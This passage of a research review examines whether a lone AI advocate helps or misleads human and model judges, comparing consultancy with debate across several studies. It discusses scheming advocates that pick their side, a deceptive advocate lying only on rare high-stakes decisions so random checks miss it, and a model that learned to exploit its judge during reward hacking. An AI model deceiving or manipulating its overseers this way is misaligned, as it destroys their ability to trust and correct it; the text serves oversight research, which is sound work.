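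The GPQA science questions come closest to separating the two gaps, because they appear in both groups. In one version, the advocate has an expert's written explanation of the answer and the judge does not. In the other, both have only the question. Since the questions are equally difficult in both versions, any difference in results should show the effect of the extra information. But Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on whole groups, and the hidden-text group also includes BoolQ, where a language model may know the answer without the article. The average for tasks with no hidden text combines school mathematics, where a judge can trace each program line by line, with questions of fact, where it can't check anything.

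Later experiments on mathematics, such as Zhou's and the Google DeepMind study of reward hacking, also measured how well the judge did without help. The advocates in these experiments defended their own answers, so the experiments do not repeat this test at a fixed share of one half.

All of the judges in the nine-task study were language models, and the people in the story experiments knew nothing about the stories beforehand. Most people already have some knowledge or opinion about a question, and Carro and colleagues found that judges of that kind fell below the unaided score.

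## What judges with views of their own do after hearing one side

Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell slightly after they heard a lone advocate. Of 80 people, 41 (51.25%) had the right answer beforehand and 39 (48.75%) had it afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. But 34 changed their answers, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right.

After hearing a case for one side, a judge who already has an opinion may keep or change it, and may end up more or less confident than before. An advocate can do harm by changing a right answer or by making the judge more confident in a wrong one, and overall accuracy does not show most of this.

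### Right answers lost and wrong ones corrected

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person judged one pair before and after three rounds with an advocate, Claude Opus 4.5. The advocate had to fit its statement into a wider story. For example, to defend the false claim that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave it up as unworkable, it had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

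They ran the same kind of session with a model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, reports a larger set of human sessions. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false, before and after three rounds with a GPT-4o advocate that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

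Both teams published percentages, and these counts follow from them:

| Judges | Sessions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, science and technology | 80 | 18 | 16 | 51.25% → 48.75% |
| People, COVID-19 | 448 | 85 | 79 | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 192 | 22 | 7 | 84.38% → 76.56% |

Only the model's loss of accuracy is statistically significant (p = .041). The model corrected 23% of its mistakes and gave up only 14% of its right answers, but it still lost accuracy because it began with far more right answers (162) than wrong ones (30). The COVID-19 judges corrected 46% of their mistakes and gave up 31% of their right answers, which left their accuracy almost unchanged.

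People in Carro and colleagues' study changed right answers about as often as wrong ones (44% and 41%). If the advocate was wrong half the time, it should have disagreed with about 40 of the 80 people. Since 34 people changed their answers, the advocate persuaded about 85% of those it disagreed with, unless some people switched away from its side.

That is close to complete deference, which would have left these people at 50%. Because they had started at 51%, deferring lowered their score very little. The sample is small, though, and judging by the number of changed answers, the real effect could be anything from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 12.

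Another 92 people read a debate instead. Nineteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it less often after a debate than after hearing one side (35%, compared with 41%), but people who started with the right answer were also much less likely to abandon it (11%, compared with 44%). The comparison is rough because the debate group started ten points lower, but it suggests that the opponent mainly helped by keeping people who were already right from switching to a wrong answer.

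### A judge that lost accuracy with debate too

Having an opponent protected Claude Sonnet 4 much less. After debates, its accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, as it lost 17 right answers and corrected five mistakes in 190 sessions. The p-value for this drop was .068, just above the usual cut-off of .05, while the p-value for the drop after a lone advocate was just below it. But the net losses were similar, at 12 answers after debates and 15 after a lone advocate, and Carro and colleagues found no significant difference between the model's scores after the two kinds of session. The missing opponent may therefore have little to do with this judge's lower accuracy.

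Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it. Asking the judge twice may also cause some of the loss. If a judge that is right 84% of the time changed 5% of its answers at random, its accuracy would drop by more than three points even if nothing it read was misleading, because most of the answers it changed would have been right. Neither team had judges answer twice with nothing persuasive in between, so it is hard to say how much of the eight-point loss comes from asking twice.

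Debate doesn't harm every knowledgeable judge. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after it read debates, and two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues tested a lone advocate only on Claude Sonnet 4, so the clearest evidence here that a lone advocate does net harm comes from one model, which also seems to do badly with debates.

### When the advocate disagrees with the first answer

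Rahman and colleagues separated their sessions by whether the advocate was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer:

| Advocate | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, so they agreed | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong, so they disagreed | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong, so they agreed | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Right, so they disagreed | 140 | 49.3% |

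In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges gave in to the advocate in 133 of the 223 sessions where it disagreed with them (60%), which is evidence against their claim that disagreement frequently triggers resistance. Advocates changed the judge's mind about three quarters of the time when they were right and about half the time when they were wrong. Right advocates were therefore 1.47 times as likely to change the judge's mind, but a judge who starts at 61.4% accuracy needs that ratio to be about 1.59 to avoid becoming less accurate.

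When the advocate agreed with a mistaken judge, the judge stayed wrong in 81% of sessions, having heard three rounds of argument for the mistake and none against it. But in 17 sessions, the judge abandoned a wrong answer after the advocate defended it, perhaps because the defence was weak enough to raise doubts. In 14 others, the judge abandoned a right answer after the advocate defended it, so the two kinds of switch nearly cancelled out.

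The two groups of people differ greatly, which the average does not show. The table gives the share of judges on the advocate's side before and after the session.

| Judges | On a right advocate's side | On a wrong advocate's side | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 86% | 36% → 71% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 61% → 82% | 42% → 53% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

When the advocate argued for the right answer, it won over mainstream and skeptical judges about equally. When it argued for the wrong one, it gained 35 points among mainstream judges but only 11 among skeptics. By the break-even formula, the advocate would leave mainstream judges worse off if it were wrong in more than about 39% of cases, and skeptics worse off above about 64%. It was wrong in about half, so it would have left mainstream judges worse off and skeptics better off.

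It's not clear why the groups differed. The advocate could cite real web pages, and Rahman and colleagues had collected reliable sources for the true version of each claim and misinformation for the false one. Judges saw the citations but had no access to the sources. People who generally accept published research might be more easily misled by a false claim with a citation, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this. They did find that advocates relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on stories, empathy or rapport, so emotional appeals are an unlikely explanation.

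The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Each person judged about seven claims, so the 448 sessions are not independent. Once Rahman and colleagues controlled for politics and experience with AI, the gap between the groups in final accuracy was not significant (p = .11).

Judges who were more confident in their first answer were also less likely to change it, whether it was right or wrong. Among judges who started with a right answer, the advocate led 41% of the least confident to a wrong one, compared with 27% of the most confident. Confident judges corrected fewer of their mistakes, 42% compared with 54%.

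Rahman and colleagues also prepared 184 claims about climate change to check whether the pattern extended beyond COVID-19, but they gave these only to model judges, not to people.

### Giving the judge a belief

Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false belief about the general topic into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, rather than finding judges who already held such beliefs, and then had the model hear the advocate. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges given a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those given a false one.

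After hearing the advocate, the model acting as judge abandoned the answer its instructions favoured about a fifth of the time, whether that answer was true or false. Judges with a true belief gave up 22% of their right answers, and judges with a false belief gave up 20% of their wrong ones, so accuracy fell in the first group and rose in the second. If the model had agreed with the advocate every time, both groups would have ended at 50%. Averaged over the two groups, accuracy went from 51.5% to 48%, which was not a significant change. The ten-point gain among misinformed judges depends on how badly they started.

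Debate pushed the two groups apart instead. Judges with a true belief went from 91% to 93%, and judges with a false one from 13% to 8%. When the model heard both cases, it tended to choose the one that matched its instructions. When it heard only one, it often went along with it. A judge can do either without recognising which argument is better.

These results may not transfer to people with real convictions. Carro and colleagues instructed the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to revise that view if it heard strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the model may have had trouble reconciling the two instructions, so some of the changes could come from following instructions.

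### Surer, but not more often right

In Carro and colleagues' study, people's confidence rose from 57% to 73% after they heard one side, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 6 points to 25. Those who began with a false belief about the topic ended up 74% sure of answers that were right 34% of the time. Debate raised confidence less, by about ten points, and raised accuracy by 16 points.

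Model judges reacted differently. After Claude Sonnet 4 heard a lone advocate, its confidence fell from 85 to 81 when it had no assigned belief and by five or six points when it had one. This happened even in the group whose accuracy improved. The drop may only mean that the model had heard a counter-argument, so it doesn't show that the model had noticed an error.

Among the COVID-19 judges with mainstream views, those who were wrong both before and after the session became about 20 points more confident with a lone advocate, compared with 10 points after a debate. The rise with a lone advocate is not surprising, because in 39 of those 48 sessions the advocate argued for the wrong answer the judge already held.

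Rahman and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After hearing a lone advocate they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave their own estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. This was chosen advocacy, and GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers knew that it was usually but not always right.

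After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, including on the questions where it was wrong. Offering some of them $15 for every correct answer did not prevent this. Half the participants also received AI-written research questions meant to help them test the answer, but these did not improve their accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the argument, whether or not that part mattered. One of their sample questions shows how this could happen. It asks for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differ in a single word, which according to GPT-4 means "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The research list includes checking whether the opening phrase means "At the funeral, I". Both options open with the same phrase, so confirming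 its meaning makes GPT-4 look competent but can't help anyone choose between them.

Someone who weighs evidence correctly can still become surer of a particular wrong answer, since good evidence sometimes misleads, but on average they should lose confidence in the AI's answer on the questions where it is wrong. If people's confidence rises on average, either they misread what they found or the sources they could find in 20 minutes tended to support the wrong answer. The second explanation is plausible for questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

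Recchia and colleagues measured no net harm from this. People with GPT-4's argument got 74% right, people who also had the research list got 73%, and a separate group of ten who used only web searches got 73%. Ten people is too few to detect a small difference, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random. But two of those ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone. The scores of people who had read the answers clustered near GPT-4's own 75%. An advocate may therefore raise weak judges' scores and lower strong judges' scores without changing the average.

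Recchia and colleagues add that an evaluator may lean towards a model's answer before any oversight begins, without hearing an argument for it, if they believe the model is highly capable and can guess what it would say.

### Advisers that are usually right

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four questions of the same kinds, talk to an older GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and answer again. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's first answer, which was right on three of the four questions.

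People noticed some of the model's mistakes. Of the 192 questions it first answered wrong, they got 72 right (37.5%). In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to their questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that an adviser that lied consistently would be harder to catch this way.

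That figure and the overall accuracy together imply that people were right about 82% of the time when the model's first answer was right. The COVID-19 judges were right 84% of the time with a right advocate and 37% with a wrong one. The two groups reacted to the AI in nearly the same way, but its help lowered accuracy by one point in the COVID-19 study and raised it by 16 in the other. The COVID-19 judges knew slightly more to begin with, and their advocate was wrong twice as often.

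Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study led by Samuel Bowman, in which people using a chatbot scored higher than either the people or the chatbot alone. On exam questions, people who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly than people who hardly talked to it. This suggests that much of the gain came from people deferring to the chatbot only when they didn't know the answer, as in the follow-or-ignore rule, and that little came from judging its arguments.

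*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation without a conversation, testing whether more persuasive AI explanations make people less accurate. In a preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time depending on the task. Some saw no explanation, while others read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

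The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't change significantly (p = .44). People followed the AI more often when it explained itself, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy partly offset each other. If an explanation makes people agree with the AI five percentage points more often regardless of whether it is right, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by only two points.

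In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found signs that the most persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it bears on persuasion but cannot show whether people did worse than they would have with no help. People were also told the correct answer after every prediction, so they could learn how reliable the AI was. Judges in the other experiments here did not get this feedback within a session.

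*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share who overrode incorrect advice (40.0% to 37.7%). The paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched their answers 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Right advice was therefore 1.4 times as likely to change their minds, close to the ratio of 1.47 in the COVID-19 sessions. If that ratio held for an advocate that was wrong half the time, the advocate would lower the average score of anyone who would score above about 59% alone.

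### Too much trust, or trust that does not track correctness

In research on AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure both, and cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance can therefore come from agreeing too often or from failing to tell good advice from bad.

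The two can be separated with the proportions used for advocates earlier. The judge agrees with right advocates a fraction h of the time and with wrong advocates a fraction 1 − g. Call the average of those two rates T, for general trust, and the first minus the second S, for how well trust separates right from wrong. Then accuracy with the advocate is

A = d + (1 − 2d)T + S/2

When the advocate is wrong half the time, d is ½ and the term with T disappears, leaving A = ½ + S/2. General trust then has no direct effect on accuracy, which depends only on separation. A judge working alone already favours the right answer more often than the wrong one, so they also have some separation, equal to 2b − 1 if their unaided accuracy is b. The advocate therefore does net harm when they leave the judge less able to separate right from wrong than the judge was alone.

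The judges who lost accuracy became worse at separating true claims from false ones. Separation dropped from 27 points to 15 among mainstream COVID-19 judges, and from 69 to 53 for Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief. Among skeptical judges it rose from 19 to 29, although both human groups became more trusting.

So judges end up worse off when they trust wrong advocates about as often as right ones. This is more likely when judges trust advocates a lot, because a judge who agrees with nearly every advocate can't agree with right ones much more often than with wrong ones.

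When the advocate is usually right, trusting it more can help, even indiscriminately. With d = ¼, each additional point of T adds half a point of accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' judges had a general trust of about 72% and a separation of about 20 points, which gives their accuracy of 71%. If they had accepted every answer, their separation would have fallen to zero, but their accuracy would have risen to 75%. Recchia and colleagues don't recommend this, since a judge who accepts everything provides no oversight.

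The mainstream COVID-19 judges scored 56%, but would have scored 63% if they had kept their first answers. A warning to trust the advocate less would have helped them if it had led them to return to those answers. But agreeing less often with every advocate, right or wrong, doesn't improve accuracy when d is ½ and lowers it when d is ¼.

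## How often the advocate argues for the wrong answer

Most of the evidence that a lone advocate leaves judges worse off comes from experiments in which the advocate argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A capable model that picked its own side would usually be wrong less often, and by the break-even formula the same arguments might then help the judge. So the case for net harm depends a good deal on whether it is reasonable to assume the advocate is wrong half the time, which researchers dispute.

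### Whether one half is the worst case

Like Michael and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues present assigning the advocate the wrong answer half the time as a worst case of RLHF. If people approve of right and wrong answers equally, training does not favor the right ones.

A judge who knows how often the advocate argues for the wrong answer does worst when that share is one half, because the side the advocate takes then carries no information. An advocate known to be wrong 90% of the time would be very useful, since the judge could pick the opposite answer. A judge who doesn't know the share and tends to agree with the advocate does worse the more often the advocate is wrong, even beyond one half.

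In *Open consultancy*, a 2024 LessWrong post, Fabien Roger urged researchers to let the advocate choose its side instead of assigning it at random. In reply, a researcher who had worked on the consultancy and debate experiments defended having the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, without claiming that this was the worst case. The researcher said that an even split makes differences between supervision methods easier to see, because the judge gains nothing by simply trusting the model, and that nobody intended to answer real questions this way.

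The same reply gave a reason to use a rate of one half even in practice. Once a model is mostly right, people would want to use their limited checking time on the cases where it is likely to be wrong, and the share of wrong answers among those cases might rise back towards one half. Roger accepted that random assignment makes sense for finding out whether debate works, but he was interested in the best way to get answers from an expert you don't trust.

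### Roger's case for letting the advocate choose

In Roger's procedure, the advocate picks a side and justifies it, and a judge estimates how likely that side is to be right. During training, that probability is the advocate's reward. After training, the side the advocate picks is the final answer, without a verdict from the judge.

He designed this for a model that may be scheming, or pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. A scheming model still has to earn reward in training, and it earns the most by arguing for the right answer if the best argument for that answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one.

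Suppose that on nine questions in ten, the judge accepts 80% of arguments for the right answer and 60% of arguments for the wrong one. On the tenth question, the wrong answer sounds better, so the judge accepts 60% of arguments for the right answer and 80% for the wrong one. If an experimenter assigns the advocate's side by coin toss, the judge is right on 60% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the tricky ones, or 58% overall. An advocate trained to be convincing will instead defend the right answer on every ordinary question and the wrong one on every tricky question. Anyone who always accepts this advocate's answer is right 90% of the time. A judge who rules on each argument is right 74% of the time, because the judge rejects 20% of the arguments for right answers.

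Even if the judge only slightly prefers the truth, the advocate will strongly favor the right answer, because it chooses based on average scores and ignores the noise. Roger argues that a single advocate can therefore work better than debate. Suppose arguments for the right answer score 51 on average with a judge and arguments for the wrong answer score 49, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the judge hears both and picks the one with the higher score, the right answer wins about 56% of the time. A single advocate that can't predict the noise does best by defending the right answer every time. Roger admits that his assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, including the assumption that hearing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is.

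Letting the advocate choose its side late can also help on questions that need long calculations. An advocate with an assigned answer has little reason to start a calculation that may contradict it, while one that is free to choose can calculate first and defend the result. Roger put a 70% probability on chosen advocacy beating both assigned advocacy and debate on the QuALITY stories, provided the advocate was trained with reinforcement learning.

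His scheme still uses the half-and-half assumption, though. If the judge learned that the advocate was usually right, it could give every answer the top score, and the advocate would then have nothing to learn from. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as if a coin toss had picked the side. He would train the judge on arguments for randomly chosen sides, using questions with known answers.

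He also thinks his method is close to RLHF, because when an answer needs a justification, a reward model's score is nearly a measure of how convincing the answer is. The main differences are that the score also depends on other things, and that the reward model may have learned some of the right answers in training.

### Khan's reply

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 story experiments, disagreed in the comments. Roger's argument assumes that how convincing an argument is stays fixed, and is higher for true answers than for false ones. Khan answered that it depends on the judge and the procedure, and that he saw no reason to expect true answers to be more convincing when there is only one advocate. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who heard either one alone might accept it. In a debate, the judge would have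 to choose between them, and comparing them could help the judge find the true answer.

The judge in the earlier example accepts 80% of arguments for right and wrong answers alike, and so is right half the time when the advocate's side is assigned at random. A schemer that chooses its own side can defend the wrong answer every time without losing any reward. The judge is then right 20% of the time, far worse than a coin toss, and anyone who simply adopts the schemer's choice is never right.

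Roger allows for this case in his post. He says that if you knew the judge couldn't tell good arguments from bad on some question, you should decide at random, without the AI. In his reply to Khan, he granted that he might have overstated the advantage of chosen advocacy, but still thought it possible to identify such questions. That is hard to do, because a judge convinced by a false proof does not feel short of information.

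Khan thought chosen advocacy was the better baseline for AI control, which studies how to get safe work from models that may be working against their overseers. The overseer's main problems there are the model's hidden intentions and a limited budget for checking, rather than a lack of expertise. He objected to using chosen advocacy where the judge understands too little to follow the argument.

The Google DeepMind study of reward hacking has since partly supported each of them. The model instructed to answer wrongly first moved towards right answers, as Roger's argument predicts, but later learned to exploit the judge.

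### A measure that leaves the share out

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that neither random assignment nor chosen advocacy is a good test. In their view, showing that debate beats random assignment is close to showing that it is better to hear both sides every time than to hear only the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing but no help in finding the best method.

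One argument against letting the advocate choose which answer to defend uses an imaginary procedure called OpenTrust, in which the advocate picks any answer and the judge believes it completely. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score higher on judge accuracy than any real method that paired a strong model with a weak judge, although it involves no supervision.

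They propose to score the advocate's incentive instead. Let p be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the advocate argues for it, and q the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the advocate argues for that. The agent score difference is

log p − log q

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive value means that an advocate who wants the judge's agreement does better by telling the truth. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1.

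The formula for the agent score difference doesn't include how often the advocate argues for the wrong answer. Suppose the judge picks the advocate's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then 60% accurate if the advocate is wrong half the time and 76% accurate if it is wrong one time in ten, but the agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases. The agent score difference measures what training on this judge would teach, not how well the judge does today.

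The measure can also score a judge with no advocate, based only on which answer the judge already favours. If it uses plain probabilities instead of logarithms, a lone advocate scores below the unaided judge exactly when an advocate who was wrong half the time would do net harm, because both comparisons reduce to how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. People who object to assigning the advocate the wrong answer half the time can therefore use this measure, but they will still be running much the same test for net harm.

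Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared a judge with one advocate to a judge with none on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the five advocates were based on Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models, some with a calculator. They used squared-error scores because logarithmic scores can become infinite. The judge scored significantly worse when it could question a lone advocate than when it had no advocate. It did better when the advocate gave one argument and took no questions, but still didn't beat its unaided score. They suspect that the exchange itself made GPT-4o-mini easier to manipulate.

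More persuasive advocates did not score significantly better or worse than less persuasive ones when the judge could question them. Having an advocate compared badly with having none, but there was no sign that persuasiveness made the result worse. A trend would have been hard to detect because the advocates' persuasiveness scores were consistently high. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative, and it used models prompted to argue for a side.

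### What happened when the advocate chose

To study chosen advocacy, Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts of Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing for each of the two answers to every question. They asked the same model each question directly and kept the transcript in which it had defended the answer it gave. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images, so it argued for the wrong answer on 12%, 16% and 29% of them, respectively.

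The first version of these results contained a mistake, which the team found after a reader noticed that the weaker judges would have scored higher by trusting the advocate. The code had selected transcripts using the answer that the weak judge's model gave instead of the advocate's answer. For example, a weak judge might score 65% alone and the advocate 84%. With the bug, the judge heard arguments for the answer it already preferred, which was right only 65% of the time, so the advocate could hardly improve its score. The team corrected the figures in July 2024, and the weaker judges' accuracy rose to roughly the level that the advocate's model reaches by itself. These judges are weaker models than the advocate and would almost certainly score lower alone, so the advocate helped them.

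The advocate helped judges because they agreed with it, but Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers warn that training on such verdicts could amplify the advocate's mistakes. When an opponent was present, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some of the right ones.

If a judge accepts the advocate's answer at the same rate T whether it is right or wrong, the separation S is zero and the earlier formula for accuracy becomes

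A = d + (1 − 2d)T

Setting A equal to the judge's unaided accuracy gives the lowest T at which the advocate does no harm. The table lists this T for each of the three measured shares.

| Dishonest share | Judge scores 60% alone | 70% alone | 80% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (hidden text) | 63% | 76% | 89% |
| 16% (no hidden text) | 65% | 79% | 94% |
| 29% (images) | 74% | 98% | Impossible |

Suppose a judge rejects the advocate's right and wrong answers at the same rate. A judge who would score 80% alone on the questions with no hidden text must therefore accept at least 94% of the advocate's answers to avoid losing accuracy. Accepting 85% gives an accuracy of about 74%. A judge who would score more than 84% alone would lose accuracy at any rate of agreement.

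### Why a small share can still do harm

Kenton and colleagues also compared judges' accuracy when the advocate chose which answer to argue for and when it was assigned one. Judges were about equally accurate either way when the advocate was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate if it had chosen the answer itself. This is probably because, as the researchers suggest, the questions it gets wrong on its own are harder.

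This changes the break-even share. Take the earlier judge who would score 85% alone, and who picks correctly 95% of the time when the advocate is right and 35% of the time when an experimenter has made it defend a wrong answer. With an advocate that is wrong on 16% of questions, the judge should score

0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.35 = 85.4%

which is slightly better than no help. But if the judge is right on only 15% of the questions that the advocate gets wrong by its own choice, the score is

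0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.15 = 82.2%

The break-even share has dropped from about 17% to 12.5%, and the advocate now does net harm. A model that chooses its own answers will look safer than it is if its effect is predicted using an error rate from an experiment that assigns the advocate its answers.

A deceptive advocate could also lie only in the cases that matter. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them important, and the advocate lies on those ten and is right on the rest. The advocate lies only 1% of the time, and a judge who always agrees with it is 99% accurate, compared with, say, 85% alone. But that judge gets all ten important decisions wrong, and would have got eight or nine of them right without help.

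Whether this does net harm depends on how much the important decisions are worth. If each is worth more than about 17 ordinary ones, the judge would have done better alone. If each is worth 100, they make up half the total value, so the share to use in the break-even formula is one half, even though the advocate lied in one case out of a hundred. The judge is also unlikely to notice in time. A random check of 100 of the decisions has about a 35% chance of finding none of the lies.

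Roger says his method can fail if a model can cause a catastrophe with a few actions. Training will eventually remove the behaviour, but perhaps too late. He says debate has the same weakness, because a debater can deliberately argue badly on the few questions where it wants the wrong side to win.

### An advocate that defends its own work

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), a paper mainly about critics, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal also tested a lone advocate that never had to defend an answer it didn't endorse. A stronger model solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the judge saw only the problem and the answer. In the other, it also read two rounds of the stronger model's defence of that answer.

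The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and the 120 puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The advocate was free to choose which answer to argue for, but it was often wrong because the problems were hard.

| Advocate and judge | Advocate wrong | Judge's errors, answer only | Judge's errors, answer and defence | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all cases |
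|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 38% | 24.2% | 19.2% | 13.3% → 18.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 40% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 16.0% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 26% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 17.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 35% | 25.1% | 23.6% | 11.3% → 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 32% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 13.0% → 13.5% |

The advocate's defence lowered the judge's error rate in four of the five pairings, by between 1.5 and 6.7 points. With the gpt-oss models it raised the rate by 1.4 points, which is small enough to be chance. The gains are uncertain too. On the puzzles they amount to six and eight fewer errors, and the smaller Qwen judge judged more problems with a defence than without one. Elasky and colleagues ran their significance tests on the benefit of adding a critic, not on the difference the defence made.

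Elasky and colleagues prefer a score called macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores for spotting correct answers and for spotting incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by always saying "correct". The defence raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.692 and slightly lowered the gpt-oss judge's, from 0.792 to 0.777. When they replaced the Qwen judge with one as large as the advocate, the defence raised the score only from 0.801 to 0.805, though with shorter instructions it raised the same large judge's score by 0.032.

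The error rates combine two opposite effects, which are easiest to see with Opus 4.5 as the judge. Opus 4.6 got 72 of 119 puzzles right and 47 wrong. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answers, it accepted 47 of the right ones and 19 of the wrong ones. After reading the defences, it accepted 69 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones. It therefore accepted 22 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones, a net gain of eight correct judgments.

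You can use these counts to estimate the result at a different share. The defence raised the judge's accuracy by 31 points when the advocate was right and lowered it by 30 when it was wrong, so the break-even share is almost exactly one half. If the same advocate had been wrong half the time and the judge had reacted in the same way, the gain of nearly seven points would have shrunk to less than half a point. For the Gemini pairing, the break-even share is about 55%. Here the assignment alone determines whether the lone advocate looks useful or useless, although it doesn't quite make the advocate harmful.

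In one puzzle, Opus 4.6, the advocate, produced a grid with 165 wrong cells. It defended the grid by describing the solution as the original pattern reflected into four quadrants. Opus 4.5, the judge, checked the grid row by row against that description, found that it matched, and approved it. One of the worked examples supplied with the puzzle contradicted the description, but the judge didn't check the description against it.

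Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more serious error if the verdicts serve as a training reward, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The defence led judges to accept more wrong answers in four of the five pairings, including three of the four in which it made them more accurate overall. A company that cared only about how often the judge was right would want the judge to see the advocate's explanation, but one that cared about what the verdicts taught the advocate might prefer to show only the answer.

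Even without the arguments, the judge gets some help from seeing the stronger model's answer. Opus 4.5 solved 29% of the puzzles by itself and Gemini 3 Flash 13%, so a judge working alone would have had far fewer correct solutions than the roughly 60% that the advocate supplied. The experiment shows what the advocate's arguments add to its answer, and on these tasks they mostly improved accuracy.

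## What limits the damage when there is still only one advocate

An overseer who can't supply an opponent can still control what the advocate may send, how long the judge questions it, how many judges vote and which verdicts count. Khan and colleagues tried several such changes on the story questions. Their judges already did better with a lone advocate than without one, so these tests can show that a safeguard raises accuracy, but not that it stops an advocate from leaving a judge worse off than with no help.

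### Quotations the judge can trust

Khan and colleagues tested how much the marked quotations mattered by having GPT-4-Turbo, with best-of-16, argue before a GPT-4-Turbo judge using quotations only, arguments only, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments only and most accurate with quotations only, both with a lone advocate and in debate.

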